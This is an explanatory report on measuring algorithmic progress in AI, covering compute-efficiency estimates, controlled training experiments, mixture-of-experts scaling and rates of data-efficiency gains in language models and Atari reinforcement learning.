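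Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, also complicates the estimates because the usual counts include only the small model's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it copied while using 3% of the training compute. A dataset that includes such models can show a 30-fold gain in efficiency even though someone had to train the large model first. Ho and colleagues left known distilled models out of their main 2025 analysis, but developers often don't say which of their models are distilled. Putting the known ones back lowered the estimate slightly, from 6 to 5, so distillation doesn't explain the high rate in that study.

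Developers may also train their models with popular benchmarks in mind, which would raise scores more than it raises general ability. The same study tested this by comparing benchmarks that leading companies report with benchmarks they don't report. Models did better on the reported ones by 0.12 units, on a scale where the frontier moves 0.55 units a year, but random splits of the benchmarks often gave differences about as large. By the study's formula, 0.12 units is equivalent to roughly a factor of two in compute. An error of that size matters little over several years, but it could distort a rate calculated from models released a few months apart.

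The rate of progress may also depend on the ability measured, so a rate from one subject may not apply to another. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 and six benchmarks to estimate the best scores that models can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of the benchmarks, the limits estimated from earlier models also fit later ones well, but in mathematics the limit kept rising. These results are hard to reconcile with a tenfold yearly gain on every ability.

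Post-training may be why the newer estimates are higher. If a dataset records only pre-training compute, any later improvement in a model appears to have required no compute. The survey estimates that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, brought a roughly 10-fold gain on tests of science and mathematics. However, these models also use more compute for each answer, so part of the improvement comes from shifting compute from training to answering.

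The trend may also have changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. An estimate based on data up to 2023 includes none of this.

Finally, few of these methods account for improvements that save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that growth in compute may account for much of the measured progress. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) replies that the effect depends on exactly how companies measure progress.

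### Progress at the frontier and catching up

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring two different rates. The catch-up rate is how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls after a leading model first reaches it. The frontier rate is how fast better methods reduce the compute needed to reach new levels for the first time.

Catch-up progress is fairly easy to observe, since both models being compared exist. Measuring frontier progress requires a comparison with a model that was never trained, such as an enormous model built in 2012 with the methods of the time, so researchers have to extrapolate from smaller models.

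Catching up is often faster than advancing the frontier because followers know that the ability is achievable, can learn from published methods and can train on text written by the leading model. The "secret sauce" study found the largest savings well behind the frontier, where the compute needed for modest ability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. At the frontier, most of the advance came from larger training runs.

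Scher's figures measure catching up, so their size depends on how efficient the leader was. One critic objected that they came mainly from xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for less efficient methods. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of the score thresholds. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, although nobody had discovered a method that much better in that week.

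Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57× to 44× per year and the median stayed at 16×, so the critic accepted that the result didn't depend on them. OpenAI's o1 would probably have reached Grok 3's threshold first, but Scher had no good estimate of its compute and had to leave it out. The critic's wider point still holds. Catching up with an inefficient leader is easier than catching up with an efficient one, so an average of the two cases doesn't describe either.

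The conversion needs the frontier rate because no AI system yet matches people across all tasks, so for general ability there is no leading model to catch up with. Even for tasks that models can already do, the catch-up rate includes compute saved by copying existing models. A small model distilled from a large one may need less compute than a human lifetime, but only because someone has already trained the large model, so it wouldn't show that AI can learn as efficiently as a person. The comparison already allows for people learning from teachers and books, because leading models also train on an enormous amount of human writing.

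The catch-up rate instead helps estimate how soon other developers could afford to train a human-level system after the first one appears. It may be the more important number for limits on training compute.

Whitfill and colleagues and the two Ho studies give the published figures closest to the frontier rate, about 3 to 6 times a year. Anson Ho's best guess of 10 includes more of the progress from post-training, which the conversion should count, but it also draws on catch-up evidence and may be somewhat high for the frontier. A reasonable central range is 3 to 10 times a year, and a wider one is 2 to 50. If Whitfill's objection is right, the true rate could be below 2.

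## Checking the rate with controlled experiments

Researchers can separate the effects of size, data and methods by training models with old and new methods under the same conditions and comparing how much compute each needs. Such experiments suggest progress of roughly 1.2 to 2.2 times a year, below the 3 to 10 times estimated from released models. However, they mostly use very small models, and some improvements only become large in big training runs.

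### Retraining with older methods

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first posted in November 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had inferred for 2012 to 2023. They began with ablations on a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapping one component at a time for its older version and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

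Most of the gains were small. A newer rule for adjusting the parameters and moving the step that keeps the network's internal values in a stable range each reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A newer way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44, a newer activation function (the operation that shapes each unit's output) by 1.17, and newer schedules for the size of the parameter adjustments by less than 1.05.

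The gains also overlapped. When the team reverted four components together, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, although multiplying the separate results predicts 3.43. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't fit it. Multiplying the gains from separate papers therefore tends to overestimate progress. The components they tested explained less than a factor of 10, and their survey of other published work added less than another factor of 10, which left most of the factor of 22,000 unexplained.

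They found much of it by comparing designs at several sizes. Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. A transformer can access all the earlier tokens directly. An LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as much to match one trained with 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

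The fitted curves show why the advantage grows. For each design, the team fitted

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

where 1.9 is the error that no model can remove. The exponent α is 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows that the LSTM's compute has to grow as the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The transformer's gain therefore grows as C^0.39, which is about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in training compute. An improvement like this, whose compute-equivalent gain changes with training compute, is scale-dependent. Changing the four smaller components together had almost no effect on the exponent.

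The other scale-dependent improvement was the compute-optimal split between parameters and training tokens, which Hoffmann and colleagues introduced with Chinchilla. OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan had earlier advised increasing parameters as C^0.73 and tokens as only C^0.27, where C is training compute. Gundlach and colleagues compared the two rules using the Chinchilla formula and found that switching to the newer one reduces the compute needed by only about 1.2-fold at 10^20 FLOP, but by nearly tenfold at 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which they take as the frontier of training compute in 2025.

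### From small runs to the frontier

At that frontier, the team estimates a total gain over LSTMs of 21,400-fold. The switch to transformers contributes a factor of 846, the better split nearly 10, and the remaining improvements less than 3. At a fixed 10^18 FLOP, the same method gives a total gain of only about 155-fold, almost all of it from the switch to transformers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) spreads both totals over 2017 to 2025 and finds that efficiency doubled about every 7 months (3.5-fold per year) along the historical path of growing compute, but about every 13 months (1.9-fold per year) at the fixed level.

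These totals depend on extrapolation. The largest transformer runs used about 10^18 FLOP and the largest LSTM runs less than 10^17, so the estimate extends the transformer's curve by five orders of magnitude and the LSTM's by six. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho objects that the degree of scale dependence might change over such a large range of compute. The LSTM curve could also understate how well LSTMs perform at scale, because researchers have spent years working out how to scale transformers and very little time doing the same for LSTMs.

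The team first estimated a total of 6,930-fold for 2012 to 2023, and later lowered it to 3,360-fold. In the revision, making the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger changes the total to 485-fold or 35,860-fold, respectively. The yearly rate is much less sensitive. Over 11 years, those two totals are equivalent to 1.8 and 2.6 times a year, compared with 2.1 for the revised estimate.

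Even the first total was about a third of what Ho and colleagues had inferred. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, or many small inventions could account for the rest. Fogelson, a co-author of the paper, has clarified that the team doesn't claim the rest must come from data.

### Crossing recipes with datasets

Patel and Han tested the effect of training data directly in an experiment for the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of training text. The recipes run from OpenAI's GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The datasets run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, made up of pages that a trained classifier picked as useful from a crawl of the whole web. They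 trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets, using up to 10^19 FLOP, about 1/60,000 of Chinchilla's training compute.

They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because loss on a fixed text would have favoured whichever dataset most resembled that text. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest recipe reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, and the newest dataset reduced it by a factor of 12. Over six years, these are efficiency gains of 1.24 times a year from models and 1.51 times a year from data. When both improved together, the gain was 1.57 times a year.

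The joint rate is surprisingly low. It compounds to about 15-fold over the six years, a third of the 44-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains of 3.7 and 12. Patel and Han conclude that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent, because adding a fixed number of points for each recipe and each dataset explains 88% of the variation in scores at one compute budget. But they measured benchmark scores, with one training run for each combination. When gains are measured in compute, multiplying the separate gains overestimates the total, as it did with the MIT team's components.

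Some individual results were also odd. The recipe from GPT-NeoX, an open model released in 2022, did worse than GPT-2's at the largest budget, though better at most smaller ones. The Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, code and scientific papers, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks favor models trained on ordinary English prose. A test of programming or science might have ranked the datasets differently.

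The experiment may understate the value of better models at the frontier. Many of the period's inventions keep large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, and small runs have neither problem. The experiment may also overstate the value of better data. Poor text harms a small model more because the model has little capacity, while a large model has room for both good and bad text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a lot of compute has to train on the same pages dozens of times. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which reports that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

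### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, provides a measurement with the data held fixed. Contestants try to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a set loss on a fixed text dataset as quickly as possible, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. Each record comes with its code and training curves. In 2026 a co-author of the MIT paper used these records to estimate how much compute each winning entry needed.

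The estimated rate from GPT-2 in 2019 to the records of 2026 is about 1.6 times a year, or roughly 30-fold in total. Since 2024, contestants have saved time almost entirely by using fewer operations, and running them faster contributed only a factor of 1.1. The savings were slightly smaller on a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

The MIT experiments also give about 1.6 times a year if the 155-fold gain at 10^18 FLOP is spread over 2012 to 2023. They match the speedrun partly by coincidence, because most of that gain comes from replacing LSTMs, and the speedrun starts with a transformer. For 2019 to 2023, which both cover, the MIT method predicts a 2.85-fold gain, while the speedrun's rate implies 6.8-fold. The MIT team may have missed some inventions, and speedrun contestants may have found tricks that work only on this one task.

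Adding a rough allowance for better data raises the speedrun's total to about 300-fold and its rate to 2.2 times a year. Much of that extra tenfold may come from how developers used the data rather than from its quality. GPT-2 probably trained on the same text about ten times, while modern copies train once on a larger collection. For a dataset of fixed size, the analysis suggests that better quality accounts for a factor of only about 2 to 4.

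### Byrnes's accounting

Byrnes tried to add up all of these contributions in February 2026, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Byrnes had no experience of training language models and relied largely on the MIT paper for the core methods. The essay splits progress since 2018 into five groups:

- **Core learning methods.** The transformer made a huge difference. Everything since then adds perhaps another factor of 10, or about 30% a year. Byrnes reaches this by allowing up to 3 for mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5 for the small components in the MIT study, and 2 for inventions the study left out.
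- **Longer inputs.** New ways of storing and processing long texts let models handle far more at once. Byrnes considers this very important but couldn't put a number on it.
- **Optimisations.** These make a given calculation run faster on given chips. They can save a lot compared with a careless first version, but they have a ceiling, because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time.
- **Data.** Developers filter text, pay experts to write examples and train models on the output of better models.
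- **New kinds of training and use.** Byrnes includes learning from human ratings, step-by-step reasoning and the use of tools, and doubts that "efficiency" is the right measure for them.

Byrnes checked this picture against nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. That is a fall of about 600-fold, which Byrnes suggests could break down as

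6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning methods) × 2.5 (optimisations) × 8 (data) = 600

Only the factors for learning methods and data reduce the number of operations. Together they reduce it 40-fold, or 1.7-fold a year, and learning methods alone reduce it about 1.3-fold a year. Byrnes presents this split only as plausible. A similar calculation for Karpathy's earlier copy of GPT-2, from 2024, gives factors of about 10 for hardware, 3 for fewer operations and 2.25 for better use of the chips. Its author warns that the inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of four.

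| Evidence | Period | Methods only, times a year | With better data, times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT experiments, at 10^18 FLOP | 2012–2023 | 1.6 | not tested |
| Patel and Han, up to 10^19 FLOP | 2019–2025 | 1.24 | 1.57 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | 2019–2026 | 1.6 | about 2.2 |
| Byrnes's split of nanochat | 2019–2026 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

### The dispute over Amodei's figure

All of these rates are far below the fourfold yearly gain that Dario Amodei guessed in 2025. A fourfold yearly gain compounds to about 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes finds that impossible to reconcile with a tenfold gain from core methods, and suspects that Amodei counts some progress twice.

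Suppose a company's chips do useful work 60% of the time. The company buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%. Amodei might call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but the figure has only returned to its earlier level, and the company's growth in training compute already includes the extra work the chips do. Multiplying that growth by 1.5 would count the engineers' work twice. The same double counting can happen when engineers adapt a model to new chips that process lower-precision numbers faster, because the improvement already appears in the chips' higher speed.

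Published data support the idea that optimisation mostly keeps up with growing systems. One commenter on the essay collected figures for the share of their chips' capacity that large training runs used. These ranged from 30% in a 2019 project to 55% in the best 2024 example, with Meta's Llama 4 at 39% in 2025. The highest figure is less than twice the lowest over six years, and Byrnes revised the essay in response to the comment.

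Other commenters defended Amodei. One pointed out that he gave 4 times a year as the current rate and cited a 2020 estimate of 1.68. Byrnes replied that progress is unlikely to be much faster now than in 2020, when there were presumably more easy improvements left to find. A commenter who sees very fast catch-up progress today disagreed. Growing research staffs could also have raised the rate. Others thought Amodei's figure obviously included better data. That would make it more believable, but someone using it in a conversion would still need to know how much of it comes from data.

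The commenter who had collected the chip figures also listed inventions that the MIT team had not tested, many of them from the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. One of these, a newer rule for adjusting parameters called Muon, saves about a factor of two. A member of the MIT team replied that the study stopped in 2023 to match the period of the 22,000-fold estimate. Byrnes's factor of 2 for omitted inventions is a guess and could easily be too low.

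The same commenter showed that DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher needed about a tenth as much compute as two open model families from 2023 to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Byrnes answered that Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books. DeepMind may also have had better methods that it didn't publish. The comparison can't separate these explanations, so Patel and Han's design, which pairs every recipe with every dataset, is more informative.

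### What small experiments miss

The main weakness of the controlled experiments is their small scale. If an improvement saves little compute at 10^18 FLOP but a great deal at 10^24, experiments on small models will miss most of its benefit. Such improvements may be common. Josephson argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

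The best evidence comes from mixture-of-experts models. These models split parts of the network into many "experts" and send each token to only a few, so a model can have many parameters but use a small fraction of them for each token. Gundlach and colleagues found such models hard to test at small sizes and took a constant twofold gain from the literature. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models at the Chinese technology company Ant Group and found that the gain over ordinary "dense" models grows with training compute.

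Their experiments used up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP to measure how the efficiency gain changes with the model's design. From the results, they predicted that at 10^22 FLOP, a mixture-of-experts model using about 3% of its experts for each token would be over 7 times as efficient as a dense model. They tested this by training two models on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model used 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token, while the dense model used all of its 6.1 billion. The mixture-of-experts model performed slightly better with about a seventh of the compute.

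This is stronger evidence than an untested extrapolation, because Tian and colleagues made the prediction before checking it with a much larger run. Their fitted formula implies that the gain grows by about a quarter for each tenfold increase in compute, from a little under 3 at 10^18 FLOP to about 7 at 10^22. The exact size of the gain is still uncertain. Forethought cites an earlier estimate of 20-fold at only 10^20 FLOP. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical analysis, describes conditions in which the saving from adding experts is mainly a constant factor.

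Replacing the MIT team's factor of 2 with 7 would raise their total at the 2025 frontier from 21,400 to about 75,000, and the yearly rate since 2017 from 3.5 to 4.1. At a fixed 10^18 FLOP, the rate would hardly change. So the evidence that small experiments miss important gains also strengthens the case that progress depends on scale.

The gains from post-training methods may also depend on scale. A model that learns from rewards for correct answers has to solve some problems before it can improve, and a very small model may solve almost none. Forethought thinks this kind of training probably becomes more valuable at scale, but the experiments here don't include it, and nobody has measured how its compute-equivalent gain changes with compute.

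### Choosing a rate for the conversion

An improvement whose benefit grows with scale can look like continuing progress long after its invention. Byrnes imagines a field that switches from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then only trains larger transformers. If the transformer's advantage grows tenfold by 2025, someone comparing each new model with an LSTM would find tenfold algorithmic progress, about 40% a year, though the methods had not changed since 2018. Gundlach and colleagues use the actual growth of training compute to calculate that the apparent gain over LSTMs rises by about 63% a year. If they compare the same models with dense transformers and keep their constant factor of 2, the gain doesn't grow.

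This matters for the conversion because the efficiency gap starts from today's methods. The compute that current methods would need to reach human ability already reflects the savings from transformers at that level. Training larger transformers may produce more capable models, but it doesn't reduce that requirement. Only new improvements can, and the relevant savings are those at compute levels between today's requirement and the compute of a human lifetime, which Forethought puts at 10^24 FLOP.

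It isn't clear how much this problem affects the observational estimates. One commenter on Byrnes's essay noted that the 2024 dataset contains many post-2018 models that vary in date and compute. In principle, a statistical fit to these models can separate the effect of better methods from that of larger runs, although the results are noisy. For comparison, frontier training compute grew almost 5,000-fold over the period in which the "secret sauce" study found only a 7.5-fold gain from shared improvements.

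A rate measured while compute was growing may also not hold if compute stops growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise ability only while there is enough training compute to use them. If compute is fixed at T, ability stops improving once algorithm quality reaches T.

But that appendix also gives a reason to doubt such a pessimistic forecast. Researchers may have developed methods that work best in large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If they had expected a fixed amount, they might have found different improvements. Forethought adds that larger runs could make new kinds of improvement possible, so past progress at 10^18 FLOP may be a poor guide to future progress at 10^27. Scale dependence is a good reason to expect slower progress at fixed compute, but it doesn't show how much slower.

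Evidence also suggests that scale isn't the whole explanation. Epoch AI observes that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, and considers better data a more likely cause. Better data also complicates the conversion, because a carefully filtered dataset lets a model reach the same score with less compute, even though the model may learn no more from each page than before. The gains from filtering are also finite, because most of the datasets in Patel and Han's experiment are selections from the same crawl of the web. Gains from distilled data mostly help developers catch up, so they don't bring models' learning efficiency closer to the brain's either.

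People also learn from selected material, such as textbooks and lessons, so it would be wrong to exclude all gains from data. Which rate to use depends on the purpose. A forecast of how much compute a developer will need for a human-level model should include gains from better data, for a rate of about 1.6 to 2.2 times a year in these studies. The rate for methods alone, about 1.2 to 1.6 times a year, is more appropriate for estimating when a machine will learn as efficiently as a brain from similar material. A 1,000-fold gap would take about 9 years to close at 2.2 times a year and 31 years at 1.25.

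These rates work better as a low case than as a replacement for the estimate of 3 to 10 times a year from released models. They leave out post-training, and they come from runs far below 10^24 FLOP. At that larger scale, mixture-of-experts designs and perhaps other improvements save more compute. The estimate from released models includes some post-training, but it also includes gains from distilled data and growing compute that don't help close the gap with the brain.

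## Measuring progress in learning from less data

All the rates so far measure compute, but a gap in data needs a separate rate, the factor by which the data needed for a fixed ability falls each year. Compute efficiency can improve without any change in data efficiency. Tian and colleagues' mixture-of-experts model matched a dense model with less compute but was trained on just as much text, and Chinchilla outperformed Gopher because it was trained on more text.

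Researchers have measured how fast the amount of data needed to learn computer games is falling, but there is no reliable yearly figure for language. The formula that Ho and colleagues fitted in 2024 includes a growth rate for effective data, but Whitfill's objection applies to that term. The best evidence for language comes from experiments in which researchers fix the amount of text and look for better ways to learn from it.

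### Patel's doubt

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel doubts that models have become much better at learning from less data over the last few years. He thinks developers have mostly broadened and improved the training data instead. He describes reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed, as a way of using compute to make good data.

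Patel's main evidence is an Epoch AI finding that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A rival can copy data by sending a leading model questions and training on its answers, but can't copy training tricks that way. Patel reasons that catching up would be harder if tricks drove most of the progress.

This is weak evidence, because rivals can also learn tricks by reading about them, and DeepSeek and other developers of open models have published many of theirs. The experiment Patel ran with Han supports him better. On the same text, their newest recipe needed 3.7 times less compute than GPT-2's. A developer following the compute-optimal rule would split that saving roughly equally between model size and text, and so would need about √3.7, or 1.9, times less text. Spread over six years, that is a reduction of only 1.1 times a year.

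But the people who designed those recipes had plenty of text and wanted to save compute, so their results don't show how much data researchers could save if they tried.

### Fixed text and unlimited compute

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford (2025) limited training data to 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on compute. They did this because the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute used for pre-training grows fourfold.

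The researchers began with the standard remedies for a shortage of text, repeating it and using a bigger model. Both help at first, but eventually the model overfits, meaning it learns accidental details of its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss they could expect from this recipe was 3.75.

The first improvement was stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero during training and makes it harder for a model to memorise. The best setting for the largest models was over 30 times the usual one. With the right setting for each size, bigger models were always better, and the losses fitted

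L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. On this text, then, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 3.43.

Ensembles reached a lower loss. An ensemble is a group of models that start from different random parameters, train separately and pool their predictions. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a loss below 3.43. Kim and colleagues estimate that an ensemble of infinitely many models, each infinitely large, would reach 3.17.

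The gain in data efficiency is the amount of text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss, divided by the 200 million tokens used. In the limit, weight decay alone gives a factor of 2.29, and adding ensembles raises it to 5.17. The models actually trained reached 2.09 with weight decay alone and 3.75 with an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models.

They repeated the comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve of the form L = E + A/D^α to each recipe. The exponents α were nearly equal, at 0.23 to 0.24, and so were the floors E. If they are exactly equal, the saving is the same at every scale:

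D′/D = (A_standard/A_improved)^(1/α)

Here D′ is the amount of text the standard recipe would need to match the improved one trained on D tokens. The reduction in text needed would then stay at a factor of five for a model trained on tens of trillions of tokens, although that is about four orders of magnitude beyond the experiments.

Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute because every member has to process every input. The team used distillation to reduce this. They generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, whose loss was 3.32, and trained one new model of the same size on a mixture of this text and the original. The new model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best single model trained in the usual way, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement with an eighth of the compute to run. Distilling a single model into a new one of the same design could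 also produce a lower loss than the first model's. Distillation still takes more training compute than the usual method, because the models that generate the text have to be trained first.

The largest gain in data efficiency reported in *Pre-training under infinite compute* is 17.5-fold, and it came from further training the 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text averaged 40.6% across three mathematics benchmarks when they pooled their answers. One copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%.

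But the comparison run on 73 billion tokens used another team's original settings. Smaller batches (less text read between adjustments to the model) and repeated text had already raised a single model's score on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%. The factor would probably have been lower if the comparison run had also used better settings.

### The Slowrun

In February 2026 Q Labs, a small company, turned the same question into a competition. Contestants in its *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) train on 100 million tokens of web text and try to reach the lowest loss on unseen text. This reverses the NanoGPT speedrun, where data is plentiful and time is short. The opening entry was about 2.4 times as data-efficient as the reference recipe. Three weeks later, on 19 March, Q Labs announced a factor of 10. Ten models of 1.8 billion parameters each, trained on the 100 million tokens, had together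 matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens.

Compute rose far more than data efficiency. The opening entry trained for 47 minutes on one machine with eight H100 chips. The March entry took about 44 hours on two such machines, which is roughly 110 times as much compute. The next month's record used three times as much compute as the March entry and lowered the loss from 3.045 to 3.001.

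The latest figure is about 12.9. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, reached it with a cheaper way of building an ensemble:

1. Instead of training every member from scratch, they train one or a few models for a long time and repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. Each time it reaches its low point, they save a copy.
2. Each new copy also learns to match the predictions of the one before it. These predictions carry more information than the bare text, because they include how likely the earlier copy thought every other word was.
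3. They give each copy a weight in the final prediction, chosen by testing combinations on a small extra sample of text.

The method needed only about 56 passes over the text to match a conventional ensemble whose members had made 256 passes in total, so it saves compute relative to ordinary ensembles. Its returns still diminish quickly, since going from 256 passes to 960 raised data efficiency only from about 12 to 12.9.

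Mandal and colleagues also report a factor of 16 when they measure accuracy on three benchmarks instead of loss. This figure is less precise because the longer run moved the estimate from 14.2 to 16 by raising average accuracy only from 65.7% to 66.0%, while the standard error on each benchmark was about one percentage point.

The Slowrun's 12.9 and the Stanford team's 5.17 are measured against different baselines. The Stanford baseline already repeats its text as often as is useful, while Q Labs compares its entries with nanochat, which makes a single pass. Training on the same text up to four times is nearly as useful as training on new text, so repetition alone could account for a good part of the difference.

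The track that limits runs to one hour gives a clearer measure of progress in methods. Between 26 February and 26 April, contestants lowered the loss on this track from 3.402 to 3.195, while run times rose only from 47 to 59 minutes. Interpolating between the data-efficiency factors of 2.4 and 10 gives a factor of about 5.5 for the later entry. Data efficiency therefore more than doubled in two months with little extra compute. The improvements include averaging parameters from different points in training, shuffling the documents, and using a U-Net design, which adds shortcuts between early and late layers.

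These results rule out a strong version of Patel's view, in which current methods offer no easy way to learn more from each page. He could still be right about what the leading developers have done, since they had little reason to learn more from each page while new text was available.

### Making new text from old

Synthetic text can also help a model learn more from a fixed collection of documents. A model normally learns from one document at a time and misses connections between documents, such as between a scientific paper and the program that implements it. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found pairs of related documents in a collection and trained a model to write the second when given the first. They used this model to generate new documents from the whole collection, then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the original and new text together.

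In their smaller test, each final model read 200 billion tokens, but only 10 billion of them were distinct real text. The results on six question-answering tests were:

| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 billion real tokens, repeated 20 times | 47.7% |
| The same text repeated 12.5 times, plus 75 billion synthetic tokens | 50.0% |
| 200 billion different real tokens | 53.2% |

The synthetic text gave 42% of the benefit of having 20 times as much real text. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of data, as benchmark scores tend to, this equals the benefit of having only about 3.5 times as much real text (20^0.42).

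In a larger test with a trillion training tokens, the method gave 48% of the benefit of having just under ten times as much real text, which is equivalent to about a threefold saving in data. Automated checks found false statements in 15% of the synthetic documents in the smaller test and 9% in the larger one, compared with 2% of the real documents.

Yang and colleagues matched compute by training every final model on the same number of tokens. This leaves out the compute needed to train the model that generates the documents and to generate billions of tokens with it.

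One unusual method starts training on data that contains no language, generated by cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at each step according to the states of their neighbours. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) generated sequences of these grids, using a small neural network with random parameters as the rule for each sequence. They trained language models to predict the sequences before any ordinary text, a stage they call pre-pre-training. Each sequence follows a new rule, so the model has to work out the rule from the earlier steps, which seems to be useful practice for language. Most of the benefit came from the attention layers, the parts of a transformer that relate each token to earlier ones.

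Models of 400 million to 3 billion parameters that first trained on 164 million tokens of these patterns reached the final loss of an ordinary model up to 1.6 times faster, counting the patterns as training tokens. The method even beat a first stage of 1.6 billion tokens of English text. On one collection, the speed-up was 1.3 times at 1.6 billion parameters and 1.6 times at 3 billion, so the gain may not be confined to small models. The effect on reasoning tests was much smaller. With 32 attempts at each problem, the share of school mathematics problems solved rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

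Other researchers have found such gains unreliable. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tested the approach in several languages, with three runs of each set-up. In some set-ups, one run saved tokens while another saved none or needed more.

### Learning from less play

In reinforcement learning, the data is experience, which researchers count in game steps or frames. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, measured the yearly rate of progress by collecting training curves from published papers and reading off how much experience each program needed to reach a fixed score.

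| Task | Time for data efficiency to double | Times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 10–18 months | 1.6–2.3 |
| Simulated robots, exact positions given | 5–24 months | 1.4–5.3 |
| Simulated robots, learning from images | 4–9 months | 2.5–8 |

The Atari rate is the most useful because it covers the most years. It begins in 2015 with DQN, DeepMind's first program to learn dozens of these games from the screen. A later result gives a similar rate. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) reports that EfficientZero about matched DQN on 26 games with 1/500 of the experience. A 500-fold reduction over not quite seven years is an improvement of about 2.5 times a year.

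Meanwhile, the most ambitious projects were using more data. The largest amount of experience per game rose from 200 million frames in 2015, about 39 days of play, to 90 billion, or nearly 48 years. Someone looking only at these totals, or at the growing training sets of language models, might have concluded that data efficiency was getting worse.

EfficientZero learns a model of the game and practises inside it. It compresses the screen into a short description, predicts how each possible action would change that description and the score, and searches through possible futures before it acts. It then trains itself to choose the actions that the search rated best. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extends the program to robot control and makes better use of old experience. As the program becomes more skilled, its early play becomes a misleading guide to what a position is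 worth, so the new version uses its current model to search from old positions again and recalculate their value. EfficientZero V2 beat DreamerV3, a leading general-purpose program, on 50 of 66 tasks.

Both versions of EfficientZero average above the human level on Atari after about two hours of play. Researchers divide each score by the human score and then average across games, so a program that scored ten times the human level in one game and zero in nine others would average exactly the human level. The original EfficientZero beat people in only 14 of the 26 games, and the second version still loses badly in some. The average is therefore a poor measure of parity, because a person can learn to play nearly all of these games reasonably well.

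Minecraft is a harder test because finding a diamond takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, or about 20 minutes for an experienced player. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), an earlier version of Dreamer found diamonds using 100 million steps of its own play and no human examples.

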